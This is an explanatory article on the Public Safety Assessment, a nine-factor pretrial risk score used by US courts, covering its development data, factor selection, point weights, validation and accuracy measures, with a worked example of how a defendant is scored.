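# The Public Safety Assessment: How a Nine-Factor Pretrial Risk Score Was Built and How Accurate It Is

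## Pretrial release and what the PSA reports to a judge

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points table that courts in the United States use when deciding what to do with an arrested person before trial. It uses nine facts about the person's age, current charge and record to produce two scores and a warning flag. These estimate how likely the person is, if released, to miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offence. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, paid for the PSA's development and gives it to courts for free.

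The decision comes soon after the arrest. In Kentucky, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page, a Supreme Court rule obliges staff to interview and assess people held on bailable offences within 24 hours. Some then leave under a standing protocol without seeing a judge. For the rest, staff bring their findings to a judge, who has roughly four choices:

- release on the person's own recognizance, which is a promise to come back
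- release with conditions, such as regular check-ins, an order to stay away from someone, or an electronic monitor
- money bail, a sum that the person or their family usually has to put up before the jail lets them go
- detention until the case ends

The law presumes the person innocent throughout, so none of these is supposed to be a punishment. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal statute that permits detention to protect public safety. The statute requires the government to show by "clear and convincing evidence", at a hearing where both sides can argue, that no set of release conditions would keep other people reasonably safe. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote in the opinion that liberty is the norm and detention before trial is the "carefully limited exception".

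The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2013) proposed the PSA as a remedy for problems it saw in pretrial detention. It said that more than 60 percent of people in American jails were awaiting trial, and that holding them cost $9 billion a year. It also said that fewer than one in ten courts used a data-driven risk assessment, and that as a result many low-risk people stayed in jail while high-risk people went free.

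### The scores, the flag and the matrix

A PSA report gives a judge two scores and a violence flag. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the foundation-supported project that distributes the PSA, defines them in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). The first score is for failure to appear (FTA), which means that the person misses a pretrial hearing, whether or not they have fled, and the court responds with a warrant or something similar. The second is for a new arrest of any kind during release, including an arrest by citation or summons, whether or not it leads to a conviction. Both scores run from 1 to 6, and higher scores mean higher risk. The violence flag is a yes or no that depends on the person's points for a new violent arrest.

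Staff can calculate these results by hand by looking up the nine facts, giving each a small whole number of points, adding the points for each outcome and reading the result off a conversion table. APPR publishes all the tables. Most of the work is searching the records, and the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* profile describes the tool as designed for automation. The version of APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) that Arizona's courts publish restricts scorers to adult criminal and court-appearance records and forbids them to use anything the person says in an interview. It also limits the PSA to adults booked into jail whose cases are still open.

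The PSA's scoring rules do not change automatically as courts score new cases, though people can revise them. The nine factors on APPR's current *How the PSA Works* page are the same as those on its 2020 sheet. Each jurisdiction draws up its own list of offences that count as violent, so the same charge may add points in one state and none in another. Otherwise, two people with identical records get identical scores wherever they are.

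The release matrix, a local table that turns the scores into suggested conditions, varies from place to place. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes a grid with FTA scores along one side, new-arrest scores along the other, and a release level in each box. A second table lists the conditions for each level, from court-date reminders at the lowest to regular monitoring at the highest. Judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, jail staff and others in the jurisdiction decide together what the matrix contains, so it reflects local policy and what the county can afford.

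In a sample matrix from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department, in California, a person with an FTA score of 4 and a new-arrest score of 4 falls in Level 1, the lowest. With the same FTA score, a new-arrest score of 5 puts the person in Level 2, and a 6 in Level 3. The county also prints a likelihood beside each score. It lists people with an FTA score of 1 as 89 percent likely to appear in court, and people with a 6, the worst score, as 65 percent likely to. The listed likelihood of staying free of arrest is 91 percent at a new-arrest score of 1, 55 percent at 5, and 47 percent at 6, the only score at which an arrest is more likely than not.

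Early users of the PSA relied on the Decision-Making Framework (DMF), which matched scores and charges to a recommended decision, which could be detention. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) describes New Jersey's version, in which a murder charge led to a recommendation of "no release" whatever the scores were. The foundation replaced the DMF with the release matrix when it opened the PSA to all jurisdictions in 2018. Under APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA*, a judge should turn to the matrix only after deciding to release someone, the matrix should recommend neither detention nor money bail, and PSA scores alone should never justify holding a person. A county may still want to address grave charges, since a first-time defendant accused of a serious violent crime can score very low. APPR accepts a note that asks judges to consider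 a stricter level in such cases, but it tells counties not to make the increase automatic. A study of the PSA in a court that used the DMF is also a study of the DMF's recommendations.

The judge is free to disregard everything in the PSA report. APPR calls the conditions in the matrix "presumptive", meaning that they are a starting point in the absence of other information. Judges usually have other information, and APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* lists the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence, family ties, work, housing, mental health, drug use, the arguments of both sides and what the victim says. A New Jersey Judiciary brochure adds the juvenile record, which the PSA leaves out. Yacoby and colleagues asked eight sitting judges, all regular users of the PSA, to decide hypothetical cases while thinking aloud. The judges gave a mixture of reasons for following the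 recommendations and for ignoring them. When the researchers also showed them how a recommendation would change if one fact in the person's record were different, no judge changed a decision. They explained that their job was to decide about the defendant in front of them. Interviews with eight judges in two states cannot show how often judges depart from the matrix, but they suggest that judges treat a PSA report as one source of information among several.

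### Who made it and where courts use it

According to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019), Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp built the PSA under contract to the foundation, using roughly 750,000 case records. All 120 Kentucky counties had been using the tool since July 2013 when the foundation announced it on 14 November that year, so the Clearinghouse profile's development date of 2016 cannot be right.

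Four states now use the PSA statewide: Kentucky (since 2013), Arizona and New Jersey (both 2017) and Utah (2018). APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists another 148 counties and cities in 24 other states as users. California has 37 of them, including Los Angeles County, which has ten million people, and New Mexico has 30. Cook County, which contains Chicago, adopted the PSA in 2015, and Harris County, which contains Houston, adopted it in 2017. The newest entries, in California, North Carolina and South Dakota, date from 2026. APPR counts hundreds of thousands of assessments a year.

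### Measuring a risk score on 100 invented people

Researchers can check the likelihoods in the Calaveras matrix against what people went on to do. They use several measures, which can lead to different conclusions, so it helps to work through them on a small made-up group.

Suppose that judges release 100 people, and police arrest 20 of them for a new offence before their cases end. The *base rate* of new arrest is then 20 percent. Base rates describe the outcome and the place, not the tool the court uses. APPR's *PSA Research* summarises studies in two counties. In Fulton County, Georgia, the base rates were 16 percent for failure to appear (FTA), 24 percent for new arrest and 7 percent for new violent arrest. In Pierce County, Washington, they were 32.5, 29.3 and 8.3 percent. When the base rate is low, the share of correct predictions is a poor test of accuracy, because someone who predicted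 that none of the 100 people in the example would be arrested would be right 80 times.

Now sort the 100 by their new-arrest scores, in three bands to keep the sums short.

| New-arrest score | People | Arrested | Not arrested | Share arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–2) | 50 | 6 | 44 | 12% |
| Middle (3–4) | 30 | 6 | 24 | 20% |
| High (5–6) | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |

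Police arrested high scorers at more than three times the rate of low scorers, so the scores do help predict arrest. The usual measure of how well a score ranks people is the *AUC*, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

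This example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 possible pairs, and a tie counts as half. Each of the 8 arrested people in the high band outranks 68 of the people who were not arrested and ties with 12, which gives 8 × (68 + 6) = 592. Each of the 6 in the middle band outranks 44 and ties with 24, which gives 6 × (44 + 12) = 336. Each of the 6 in the low band outranks nobody and ties with 44, which gives 6 × 22 = 132. The total is 1,060 out of 1,600, an AUC of 0.66. That is respectable by the conventions of criminal justice research. APPR's summary of the Fulton County study labels an AUC of 0.62 "fair" and one of 0.65 "good".

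Yet of the 20 people with high scores, police arrested 8. The other 12 are *false positives*, people classed as high risk who were not arrested. Statisticians call the share of flagged people who do have the predicted outcome the positive predictive value, which here is 8 in 20, or 40 percent. Forecasting arrest for everyone with a high score would therefore be wrong 60 percent of the time, even though the score ranks people well above chance. It would also miss 12 of the 20 people police arrested, who had low or middling scores.

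The percentage of false positives depends on the denominator. The 12 high scorers who were not arrested make up 60 percent of all high scorers, but only 15 percent of the 80 people who were not arrested. Researchers usually mean the second figure by "false positive rate". Both figures are correct, so a defender of a tool can cite 15 percent while a critic cites 60.

A defender of the PSA can also reasonably object that the word "wrong" is unfair, because a high score does not predict that a particular person will be arrested. It places them in a group with a certain rate of arrest. *Calibration* measures whether the rate attached to a score matches what happens. If the local matrix lists high scorers as 60 percent likely to stay free of arrest, it is exactly right for this group, since 12 of the 20 did. If it listed 90 percent, it would be badly wrong, but the AUC would still be 0.66, because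 the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. APPR concedes in its guide that a jurisdiction new to the PSA does not know its own rates and may have to start with those from the places where researchers developed and tested the tool.

A score can also be calibrated for a whole group but not for the subgroups within it. If the 20 high scorers were ten men and ten women, and police arrested six of the men and two of the women, the figure of 40 percent would be correct for the whole band. It would be too low for the men, whose arrest rate was 60 percent, and too high for the women, whose rate was 20 percent.

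False positives still do harm when a score is well calibrated, because a judge must either release or detain each person. If a court detained everyone in the high band, it would jail 12 people who would have stayed out of trouble in order to prevent the arrests of 8. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable is a question of law and policy that can't be settled by measuring the AUC.

The rarer the outcome, the smaller the share of flagged people who go on to have it. Suppose that only 5 of the 100 are arrested for a violent offence, and that a flag separates them from the rest as well as the high band did for arrests in general. The flag then picks out 2 of the 5 (40 percent) and about 14 of the other 95 (15 percent). Only 2 of the 16 flagged people, or about 12 percent, are arrested for a violent offence, compared with 40 percent in the earlier example, even though the flag ranks people equally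 well. New violent arrest had by far the lowest base rate of the three outcomes in both Fulton and Pierce Counties, so this problem affects the violence flag most.

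## How the PSA was built and what its designers claimed

Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp started preliminary research for the PSA in 2011 and finished the tool in 2013. Most earlier pretrial tools were built from a single county's records, which gave other counties little reason to trust them. Some also relied on very small samples. *The Public Safety Assessment* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2018) describes one that Lowenkamp and two co-authors had derived by testing 64 items on 342 people. A few tools drew on several places, but they combined the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest into one total. A judge could not tell from that total which risk to address, and a court-date reminder may reduce missed appearances without preventing new arrests. The foundation wanted a tool that used records from many places and scored the two risks separately.

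### The nine datasets

The developers used existing records rather than collecting new ones. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, an undated note from Arnold Ventures, they looked for datasets that covered more than one jurisdiction and had already been used to build or validate a pretrial tool still in use. Nine datasets qualified.

| Dataset | Coverage | Jurisdictions |
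|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Whole state | 120 |
| Virginia | Ten pretrial agencies | 35 |
| Colorado | Ten counties, including Denver | 10 |
| Connecticut | Whole state | 8 |
| Ohio | Seven counties | 7 |
| Florida | Six counties | 6 |
| Maine | Three counties | 3 |
| *Seven states together* | | *189* |
| Federal pretrial services | All federal districts except Washington, D.C. | 93 |
| District of Columbia | Its own pretrial agency | 1 |
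| *All nine datasets* | | *283* |

(The note lists Denver both as a city and as a county. The states add up to 189 only if it counts once.)

This is the source of the "roughly 300 jurisdictions" in APPR's description of the PSA. The foundation wrote "more than 300" in its launch announcement, which was higher than its own count.

The number of jurisdictions also overstates how varied the data were. Kentucky's counties, which share one court system and one pretrial agency, and the federal districts together make up three-quarters of the 283 jurisdictions. Of the four states that now use the PSA statewide, Kentucky contributed state court records, but Arizona, New Jersey and Utah did not. California, where 37 counties and cities have since adopted the tool, did not contribute any either.

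The federal cases raise a more serious doubt. DeMichele and colleagues put them at about 900,000 of the nearly 1.5 million cases that the developers gathered. Federal defendants are an odd group to use for learning about county courts, if only because no other courts hear immigration charges. In a 2012 paper that DeMichele and colleagues quote, Lowenkamp himself and two co-authors wrote that federal defendants differed enough from others "to warrant development of a tool using federal data". If so, their cases may be a poor basis for a tool used in other courts.

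How much the federal cases shaped the PSA is uncertain, because the developers analysed only about half of the cases they gathered and the foundation's documents do not give the federal share of that half. If 900,000 of the 1,515,051 cases gathered were federal, about 615,000 were not. The developers analysed 746,525 cases, so at least 131,000 of those, or 18 percent, were federal. That minimum assumes they kept every non-federal case. If they instead dropped federal and non-federal cases at the same rate, the federal share was 59 percent.

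The developers can reasonably answer that they were looking for the factors that best predicted failure across jurisdictions. An unusual mixture of data helps with that, because a factor that predicts failure among federal defendants, in Cleveland and in rural Kentucky is unlikely to be an accident of one place. The mixture is a drawback when the aim is to estimate how often people with a given score will be arrested in one particular county.

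The rule that a dataset must already have been used for a pretrial tool also limited the choice of data. The foundation estimated that fewer than one in ten courts had a data-driven tool in 2013, so the state and local records came from the minority of places that already kept and studied pretrial data. People may behave differently in a county that has no pretrial staff and where nobody reminds them of their court dates. The rule also limited the developers to factors that earlier researchers had recorded.

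The records run from October 2001 to December 2011, according to a Stanford Law School fact sheet that a researcher at Arnold Ventures reviewed. Many of the 768,526 cases that the developers excluded concerned people whom judges never released, so nobody can know how they would have behaved. The data note gives only this reason. The fact sheet also cites incomplete data, and Virginia Bersch's February 2016 slides for North Carolina describe the remaining cases as those with information on both risk factors and outcomes. None of these documents shows how many cases were excluded for each reason. That breakdown would be useful because a county with poor records could lose most of its cases to incomplete data and still count as one of the 283 jurisdictions.

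The remaining sample was still about a third larger than the 565,178 defendants behind the federal courts' own tool. A large sample reduces random error. If 20 percent of 746,525 randomly chosen people missed court, the margin of error on that figure would be less than a tenth of a percentage point. But these people were not randomly chosen, and adding more cases from the same places would not make them more like the people in Los Angeles or Newark. The fact sheet acknowledges that data from so many jurisdictions could suffer from sample bias and measurement error.

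### From 960 candidate factors to nine

The nine datasets contained 960 candidate factors. These covered charges, criminal records, drug and alcohol use, mental health, education, work, housing, family and ties to the community. The total probably includes some facts several times, because each dataset would have recorded things like an earlier missed court date in its own way.

The data note has only one sentence on how the factors were selected. It says that the team conducted a meta-analysis, followed by bivariate and multivariate analyses, all of which are standard methods.

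A *meta-analysis* combines results from separate datasets. For example, people who have missed a court date before might miss court more often than others by 12 percentage points in Ohio, 8 in Florida and 10 in Kentucky. An analyst would average these differences, usually giving more weight to the larger datasets, and check whether the effect holds everywhere. The method suits this project because its nine datasets do not all record the same things. It is unclear whether the developers ran a new meta-analysis on their own data or relied partly on an older one. Bersch's slides cite a 2011 meta-analysis of pretrial predictors that Lowenkamp co-wrote. DeMichele and colleagues summarise its correlations as significant but weak, with the strongest for factors such as prior convictions, earlier failures to appear and juvenile arrests.

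A *bivariate* analysis takes one factor at a time and compares people who have it with people who do not. A *multivariate* analysis, such as a regression, includes several factors together and estimates what each one adds when the others stay the same. A factor that looked strong on its own can add almost nothing once the others are included. For example, nearly everyone who has served a jail sentence also has a conviction, so some of the apparent effect of the sentence may be due to the conviction.

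The PSA's nine factors are probably not flukes, even though its designers tested 960. By the usual standard of statistical significance, about one useless factor in twenty will look predictive, so 960 useless factors would produce about 48 apparent predictors. But in a sample this large a fluke would be a very small effect, and earlier research had already pointed to criminal history. The size of the nine factors' effects is a more interesting question, but the data note is hard to interpret on this point.

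It reports that the rates of FTA and new arrest rose "by 5 percent or more" when any of the nine chosen factors was present. If this means five percentage points, a factor that just met the standard would raise a failure rate of 20 percent to 25 percent. If it means a relative increase, the same factor would raise the rate only to 21 percent, which would matter little to a judge. The wording allows either meaning, but percentage points are more likely. Nine relative increases of 5 percent, multiplied together, would raise an arrest rate of 10 percent to about 15.5 percent, whereas people with the highest new-arrest score had a rate of 55 percent. At least some of the factors must have produced relative increases much larger than 5 percent.

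It is also unclear whether 5 percent was a cutoff. The sentence describes only the nine factors the developers chose. It does not give a rule that they applied to all 960, or the number of rejected factors that would have passed. Taken literally, it also implies that each of the nine raised both rates by that much (and nearly doubled the rate of new violent arrest). Yet no score uses all nine. A current charge for a violent offence, for instance, adds nothing to either the FTA score or the new-arrest score. Presumably the multivariate analysis showed that it contributed too little once the other factors were in the model, but the foundation's documents omit the results of that analysis. They also omit the results for the interview-based factors, which the developers tested and found unhelpful.

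The last step was to turn the results into points. Lowenkamp told the Stanford researchers that the developers based the weights on rounded odds ratios from logistic regression. The *odds* of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who don't. If police arrest 20 of 100 people without a pending charge, the odds of arrest are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If they arrest 40 of 100 people with a pending charge, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing 0.67 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 2.7, which rounds to 3.

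Logistic regression estimates these ratios for all the factors at once. It fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability of failure and each x is 1 if the person has the factor and 0 if not. The odds ratio for a factor is e raised to the power of its b.

A table that adds rounded odds ratios departs from the regression that produced them, because the b's add up but the odds ratios multiply. For example, four factors with odds ratios of 1.2 earn one point each and together roughly double the odds (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). A single factor with an odds ratio of 4 also earns four points, but it quadruples the odds. Two people with equal totals could therefore have quite different risks. Scaling and rounding the b's would have followed the regression more closely.

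Lowenkamp said that rounding the weights made scoring easier and the tool more general. The second reason is plausible because exact weights reflect quirks of the nine datasets, and removing those quirks may help a tool meant for hundreds of courts more than the lost precision hurts it. Outsiders cannot calculate how much precision was lost because the foundation published the points but not the regression coefficients.

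### Outcome rates at each score

The developers then calculated the failure rate at each score. The table shows these rates beside those from Kentucky, the first state to use the PSA. The Kentucky rates come from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) and cover 56,866 people who entered jail and were released between July and December 2013.

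| Score | New arrest, development data | New arrest, Kentucky | FTA, development data | FTA, Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 15% | 5% | 15% | 8% |
| 3 | 23% | 9% | 20% | 11% |
| 4 | 30% | 12% | 31% | 17% |
| 5 | 48% | 17% | 35% | 23% |
| 6 | 55% | 23% | 40% | 30% |

In the development data, the rates of new arrest and missed court dates both rise with each increase in the corresponding score. People with the highest new-arrest score were more than five times as likely to be arrested as people with the lowest, and people with the highest FTA score were four times as likely to miss court. The new-arrest rate is 18 percentage points higher at a score of 5 than at 4, but only 5 points higher at 2 than at 1.

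A person with a high score may still avoid arrest and come to court. Of the people with a new-arrest score of 6, 45 percent were not arrested again, and 60 percent of those with a failure-to-appear score of 6 came to court.

The 55 percent figure is an average over people who scored a 6 for different reasons, and any one person's risk may be higher or lower. The foundation's *Risk Factors and Formula* (2016) assigns the same new-arrest point total to a 21-year-old with a pending charge and no record as to a 45-year-old with misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, a past jail sentence and no pending charge. Their real risks could easily differ, but the score would not reflect that. A judge who knows other things about the two may have good grounds for treating them differently.

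The developers also measured these rates on the same cases they had used to choose the factors and weights. Almost any tool looks more accurate on the data used to build it than on new data. With so many cases and so few factors, the difference was probably small. Using the tool in a new time or place is a harder test, as the Kentucky results show.

The scores still ranked people well in Kentucky, where both rates rose with every point. But at every new-arrest score, the Kentucky rate was less than half the rate in the development data. A Kentucky judge who relied on the developers' figures would have thought that a person with a new-arrest score of 6 was more likely than not to be arrested, when police actually arrested fewer than one in four people with that score.

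The foundation warned that the rates might rise slightly because a small number of the Kentucky cases were still open, but that cannot account for a gap this wide. Kentucky may have closed its cases faster or recorded fewer arrests, or the people its judges released may have been less risky than others with the same scores. The development data included all 120 Kentucky counties, so a lack of data from the state does not explain the gap. Pooling those counties with federal defendants and six other states produced averages that did not fit Kentucky.

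Bersch's slides contain a second example, a grid of scores and outcomes for about 30,000 people in an unnamed place. The highest new-arrest rate shown in any box is 26.1 percent.

The PSA still ranked people by risk in the new setting, but its scores no longer corresponded to the same likelihoods. This matters wherever a court prints likelihoods next to scores. The sample matrix from Calaveras County gives people with a new-arrest score of 6 a 47 percent chance of staying free of arrest, close to the 45 percent in the development data. In Kentucky, 77 percent of people with that score stayed free of arrest. If Calaveras is like Kentucky, its matrix greatly understates that chance.

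### The public claims

Anne Milgram, then the foundation's vice president of criminal justice, introduced the PSA to a wide audience in a TED talk, *Why smart statistics are the key to fighting crime*. According to NYU Law's notice of the talk, she gave it in San Francisco in October 2013, about three months after Kentucky began using the tool. Milgram said the foundation had collected 1.5 million cases from "every single state in the country". The foundation had collected that many cases but analysed half of them. Every state was represented, but 43 of them only through the federal courts.

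The launch announcement a month later gave the correct number, 750,000. But in its 2016 *Risk Factors and Formula*, the foundation wrote that it had created the PSA "using" 1.5 million cases, without mentioning that it had dropped half of them. It repeated the larger figure when Harris County adopted the tool, in *Data-Driven Tool Gives Harris County Judges New Way to Assess Defendants*. NPR's *How Can Smarter Statistics Help Us Fight Crime?* broadcast the figure again in January 2018, along with Milgram's remark that any judge in the country could use the tool because it came from a "universal data set". APPR has since gone back to 750,000, but it still calls the records the "largest, most diverse" set of their kind. "Largest" is plausible, but "most diverse" is hard to reconcile with data in which one state and the federal courts supply three-quarters of the jurisdictions.

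The exaggeration was unnecessary, since 750,000 cases is plenty for choosing nine factors. The Harris County announcement contains a worse mistake: it describes the nine factors as those that "most often exist" among people who commit crimes or miss court. A factor is predictive only if it is *more* common among people who fail than among people who don't, which is what the bivariate analysis tests. For example, most people who are arrested on release probably own a phone, but that doesn't make phone ownership predictive, because most people who aren't arrested probably own one too.

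The foundation also claimed at the launch that the PSA could "accurately, quickly, and efficiently" assess risk. Judging by the quotations from its November 2013 research summary in the Stanford fact sheet, it meant that the likelihood of failure increased "with each successive point on the scale". The summary also reported similar failure rates across race and gender. In 2014 the foundation wrote that the tool was predicting outcomes in Kentucky "with a high degree of accuracy", based on a chart that again showed failure rates rising with the score.

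Rates that rise from one score group to the next are good evidence that the score carries information, but they do not show how much. A tool can put its six groups in the correct order and still separate individuals poorly if nearly everyone lands in the middle groups. The launch claim was fair if "accurately" meant "better than chance", but a judge would probably take it to mean something stronger.

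Milgram offered a more modest standard on NPR. She argued that all data contain bias and that the test for a tool is whether it improves on the current system, in which judges go by instinct. That test is sensible, but the development work could not show whether the PSA passed it, because it compared people with different scores and never compared the scores with judges' own predictions. When Milgram told the TED audience "we know it works", she was talking about data analysis in general and used Google and baseball teams as examples.

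She also announced that her goal was for every judge in the United States to use a data-driven risk tool within five years. The foundation's own tool came nowhere near that level of use. DeMichele and colleagues counted a little over 38 state and local jurisdictions using the PSA in the winter of 2018. Now, 13 years after the talk, four states use it statewide.

### Validation before the tool spread

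Developers can guard against overstating a tool's accuracy by testing it on cases they didn't use to build it. The foundation's 2013 summary mentions such a test on historical data from "one state and one major city", but doesn't name them. By February 2016, according to Bersch's slides, the test had grown to over 500,000 cases from two unnamed states and three unnamed localities, in the Northeast, the Southwest and the Midwest. Prospective studies in the first courts to use the PSA were still in progress.

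APPR now says the validation on over 500,000 cases took place "immediately" after development. That may be correct, but the descriptions from November 2013 and 2016 differ. Either the developers added places later, or the first description left some out.

APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment*, a research summary revised in April 2021, states that the 500,000 cases came from "a different mix of jurisdictions". The summary cites studies for later validations in New Jersey, Texas and elsewhere, but for this claim it cites a lesson plan that APPR wrote to educate local officials. A different mix may still include some of the original jurisdictions, and because the two states are unnamed, nobody can rule out that Kentucky was one of them.

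The bigger problem is that the foundation reported the size of this test but not its results. A validation on half a million cases could show that a tool is excellent or barely better than chance. DeMichele and colleagues (2018) found that nobody outside the project had yet validated the PSA, although judges were by then using it in thousands of release decisions a day.

### What the foundation has published

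At first the foundation kept even the scoring rules secret. According to DeMichele and colleagues, the pilot courts learned the factors, weights and procedures but had to sign nondisclosure forms. A defendant in one of those courts could therefore receive a score without any public explanation of how the court calculated it. The foundation had released the full points table by 2016.

It does not appear to have released a full technical report on the development work. The public documents are the 2013 research summary, the data note, fact sheets and slides. In April 2015, Milgram, VanNostrand and two co-authors published a six-page commentary on pretrial risk assessment in *The Risk Assessment Era*, an issue of the *Federal Sentencing Reporter*. APPR's 2021 summary refers readers to the data note for an account of how the PSA was developed. APPR's research page groups studies of the PSA under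 validation and implementation, with no heading for development.

Stanford's fact sheet confirms that the researchers calculated AUCs from the development data, along with true and false positive rates, but neither it nor the foundation's own documents give the figures. Readers cannot work out the AUCs from the outcome rates alone, because an AUC also depends on how many people received each score. If equal numbers had received each new-arrest score from 1 to 6, the development rates would imply an AUC of 0.72. If instead half had scored 3, with 20 percent each at 2 and 4, 5 percent at 1, 4 percent at 5 and 1 percent at 6, the same rates would imply an AUC of 0.61. DeMichele and colleagues use bands in which 0.72 is excellent and 0.61 is fair.

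The underlying records do not appear to be public either. They are criminal records that belonged to other agencies, so the foundation may have had no right to share them. But publishing the regression coefficients or the number of people who received each score would not harm anyone's privacy. Without these figures, outsiders cannot check the choice of factors or the rounding of the weights. They can still test the finished tool, because the points are public and any court with good records can compare its own scores with later outcomes.

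## The nine factors, their points and why they were chosen

One of the PSA's nine factors is the person's age, and another concerns the current charge. The other seven come from the person's past: a pending charge, three kinds of conviction, recent and older missed court dates, and any jail or prison sentence. APPR assigns the following points for each outcome.

| Factor | FTA | New arrest | New violent arrest |
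|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Age at current arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – |
| 2. Current violent offence | – | – | 2, plus 1 if 20 or younger |
| 3. Pending charge at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 4. Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| 5. Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind (4 or 5) | 1 | – | 1 |
| 6. Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
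| 7. Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | – |
| 8. Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| 9. Prior sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| *Maximum* | *7* | *13* | *7* |

A second table converts the totals to scores. For new violent arrest, the court sees only the flag.

| Score | FTA points | New-arrest points | New-violent-arrest points |
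|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 4 (flag) |
| 5 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 5 (flag) |
| 6 | 7 | 9–13 | 6–7 (flag) |

The steps are uneven because the developers merged point totals whose outcomes they could not tell apart. For example, people with 3 FTA points missed court at about the same rate as people with 4, according to *Evidence to Move Forward*, a study of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026).

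Only people who have missed court before can get an FTA score above 3, since a pending charge and a conviction add only 2 points in total. The violence flag depends heavily on the current charge. A person facing a nonviolent charge gets the flag only if they also had another charge pending and have at least three violent convictions. But a violent charge alone is not enough for the flag. A 19-year-old with no record who is charged with murder has 3 points, one short of the cutoff.

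### A worked case

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has one pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction for which he served no time, and one missed court date from last year.

- **FTA:** 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed date make 4 points, which convert to a score of 4.
- **New arrest:** 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date make 7 points, which convert to a score of 5.
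- **New violent arrest:** 1 point for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction make 2 points, so there is no flag.

If police had arrested him a week later, after his 23rd birthday, he would have had 5 new-arrest points instead of 7, and a score of 4 instead of 5. His other two results would have stayed the same. In the development data, the arrest rate was 48 percent at a score of 5 and 30 percent at a score of 4. In Calaveras County's sample matrix, he would have moved from Level 2 to Level 1. Risk declines gradually with age, but a table with a single age cutoff applies the whole decline on one day.

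When staff rescore a case, the cutoff can also lower a defendant's new-arrest score even though he has missed another hearing. Suppose the court releases the man, he turns 23, and he then misses a hearing. Police arrest him on the warrant but do not charge him with a new offence. Under APPR's scoring manual, staff update only his age and his missed court dates. His FTA score rises from 4 to 5. But his new-arrest score falls from 5 to 4, because he gains only 1 point for the second missed date and loses 2 for his age.

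Jail sentences also have a sharp cutoff, at 14 days. If the man had received 14 days in jail for the old misdemeanour, his original new-arrest total would have been 9 and his score 6. A 13-day sentence would have left his score at 5.

### Leaving out the interview

In its 2016 list of the factors, the foundation said these nine "best predict" the three outcomes. The developers also preferred them because staff can find all nine in official records. Many older tools also required an interview about topics such as work, housing and drug use, so the developers had to show that a tool didn't need one.

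The designers' main evidence for leaving out interview items came from Kentucky, which used a 12-item tool before it adopted the PSA. On the records of more than 190,000 defendants, a version of that tool without the interview items predicted outcomes as well as the original. The designers also reported that when they built the PSA, interview items did not improve predictions once the model included the nine factors.

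The Kentucky test included so many defendants that its result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test removed only a few questions from one tool. If those questions were poor or carried few points, dropping them would have made little difference, even if better questions could have helped. The claim about the PSA is broader, but it also covers only the questions that earlier researchers had thought to ask.

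The best evidence on the other side comes from King County, Washington. The county's Personal Recognizance Interview & Needs Screen (PRINS) combines criminal records with people's answers in jail to questions about their housing, work, schooling and drug use. Hamilton, Ursino and Kigerl (2024), in *Advancing pretrial assessments*, reported that PRINS was more accurate than the PSA and two other common tools.

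In an evaluation for the county, *Personal Recognizance Interview & Needs Screen (PRINS) Evaluation and Revalidation*, Hamilton, Kigerl and colleagues used data on 28,147 defendants to build a second version of PRINS. Its AUC was 0.73 for missed court dates, compared with 0.70 for the PSA, and 0.73 for any new offence, compared with 0.67 for the PSA.

Hamilton and colleagues also report a larger advantage, averaging 0.08 across seven outcomes. That comparison is less fair to the PSA because the outcomes include property, drug and domestic violence offences. The PSA has no separate scales for these, so the researchers used its general scores for new arrest and new violent arrest.

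Even the smaller advantage is partly due to the researchers choosing the PRINS's items and weights using King County cases, while the PSA kept the points its developers had derived elsewhere. To avoid testing the PRINS on the cases used to build it, the researchers used *k-fold validation*, which meant splitting the sample into parts, building the model on all but one, testing it on the part left out, and repeating this for each part. This is good practice, but every case still came from the same county and the same few years. Tools tend to lose accuracy when used in a new place, which the American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* calls "predictive shrinkage". The PRINS's local fit is a real benefit in King County, but it is not evidence that another county would gain by adding an interview.

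The tools also differ in many ways besides the interview. The PRINS uses many more facts from the records, including juvenile cases, protection orders and separate counts of drug, property and weapons convictions. It also has different weights for men and women. The researchers chose from 39 items, and one of the models for any new offence uses 37. To find out what the interview contributes, they would have to compare the PRINS with and without its interview items, as the Kentucky researchers did with their tool.

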